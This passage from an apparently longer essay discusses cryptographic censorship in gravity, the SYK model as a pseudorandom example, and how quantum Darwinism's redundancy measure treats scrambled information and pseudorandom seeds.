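The theorem assumes that an efficient algorithm for the first step exists and behaves smoothly, which Engelhardt and colleagues support with physical arguments but don't prove in general. The larger assumption is that gravity produces pseudorandom evolution. The theorem shows that a horizon exists, but not that it hides a singularity (a place where the curvature of space becomes infinite). They separately conjecture that all but the smallest singularities must lie behind horizons, which they call Quantum Cosmic Censorship.

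Golmohammadi (2026), in *Pseudorandom Dynamics in the SYK Model and Cryptographic Censorship in JT Gravity*, gives the SYK model as an explicit example. The model consists of many quantum particles that all interact with random strengths, and at low energies it corresponds to a simple theory of gravity with one dimension of space and one of time. The random strengths act as the key. Golmohammadi conjectures that no efficient quantum algorithm can distinguish the model's evolution from a random operation. The evidence is that the model's energy levels have the statistics of random matrices and that a class of simple tests fails to find a difference.

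Under that conjecture, nearly all states in a suitable energy range have horizons. Golmohammadi also identifies the length of the black hole's interior as a quantity that the learning algorithm gets wrong. The algorithm predicts a roughly constant length, while the true length grows steadily.

The SYK model is closer to hidden structure that nobody planted, since physicists study it as an example of quantum chaos, not as a cipher. But it is a theoretical model, and its hardness is conjectured. The arguments about wormholes and horizons also concern negatively curved space, and our universe isn't known to have an equivalent boundary theory.

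### Quantum Darwinism

Physicists have their own redundancy-based account of objectivity, quantum Darwinism, which Wojciech Zurek and colleagues developed. It explains why people agree about where a chair is even though measuring a quantum system usually disturbs it. People usually locate the chair by intercepting a small fraction of the light that has bounced off it, rather than by measuring the chair itself, and other fractions carry the same information to everyone else.

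*Quantum Darwinism* (2009) defines the redundancy of a fact as the number of separate fragments of the environment that each supply nearly all the classical information about it. If a fraction f of the environment is just enough to supply that information, the redundancy is 1/f. A fact is objective when its redundancy is large, because many observers can then learn it independently without disturbing the system. *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (2010) calculates that ordinary light scattering off an object produces an enormous number of records of its position.

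This account excludes scrambled information. Suppose each of 1,000 qubits in the environment records whether a system is 0 or 1, which gives a redundancy of 1,000. A random operation on all 1,000 qubits destroys none of this information, but afterwards any 400 of them share less than 2^−190 bits with the system, while any 600 share essentially all the information. *The Rise and Fall of Redundancy in Decoherence and Quantum Darwinism* (2012) shows that nearly all possible states of a system and its environment are scrambled in this way, with a redundancy of about two. An observer with a small fragment of the environment learns almost nothing about the system, however powerful their computer, because the fragment contains almost no information about it.

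The correlations in the expanded gas fail the redundancy condition for a similar reason, since no chunk of ordinary size contained them. Any fact about a black hole that can be recovered only with most of its radiation would fail it too.

However, a pseudorandom seed passes this test. If a computer sends out 1,000 blocks of F's output, each in a separate flash of light, every flash determines the seed, so the redundancy is 1,000. *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021) describes redundancy as the number of times observers can independently extract the same information, but the formula measures the information each fragment contains, not the work of extracting it. Quantum Darwinism would therefore classify the seed as objective, along with the chair's position, even though an observer who caught every flash still couldn't find the seed.
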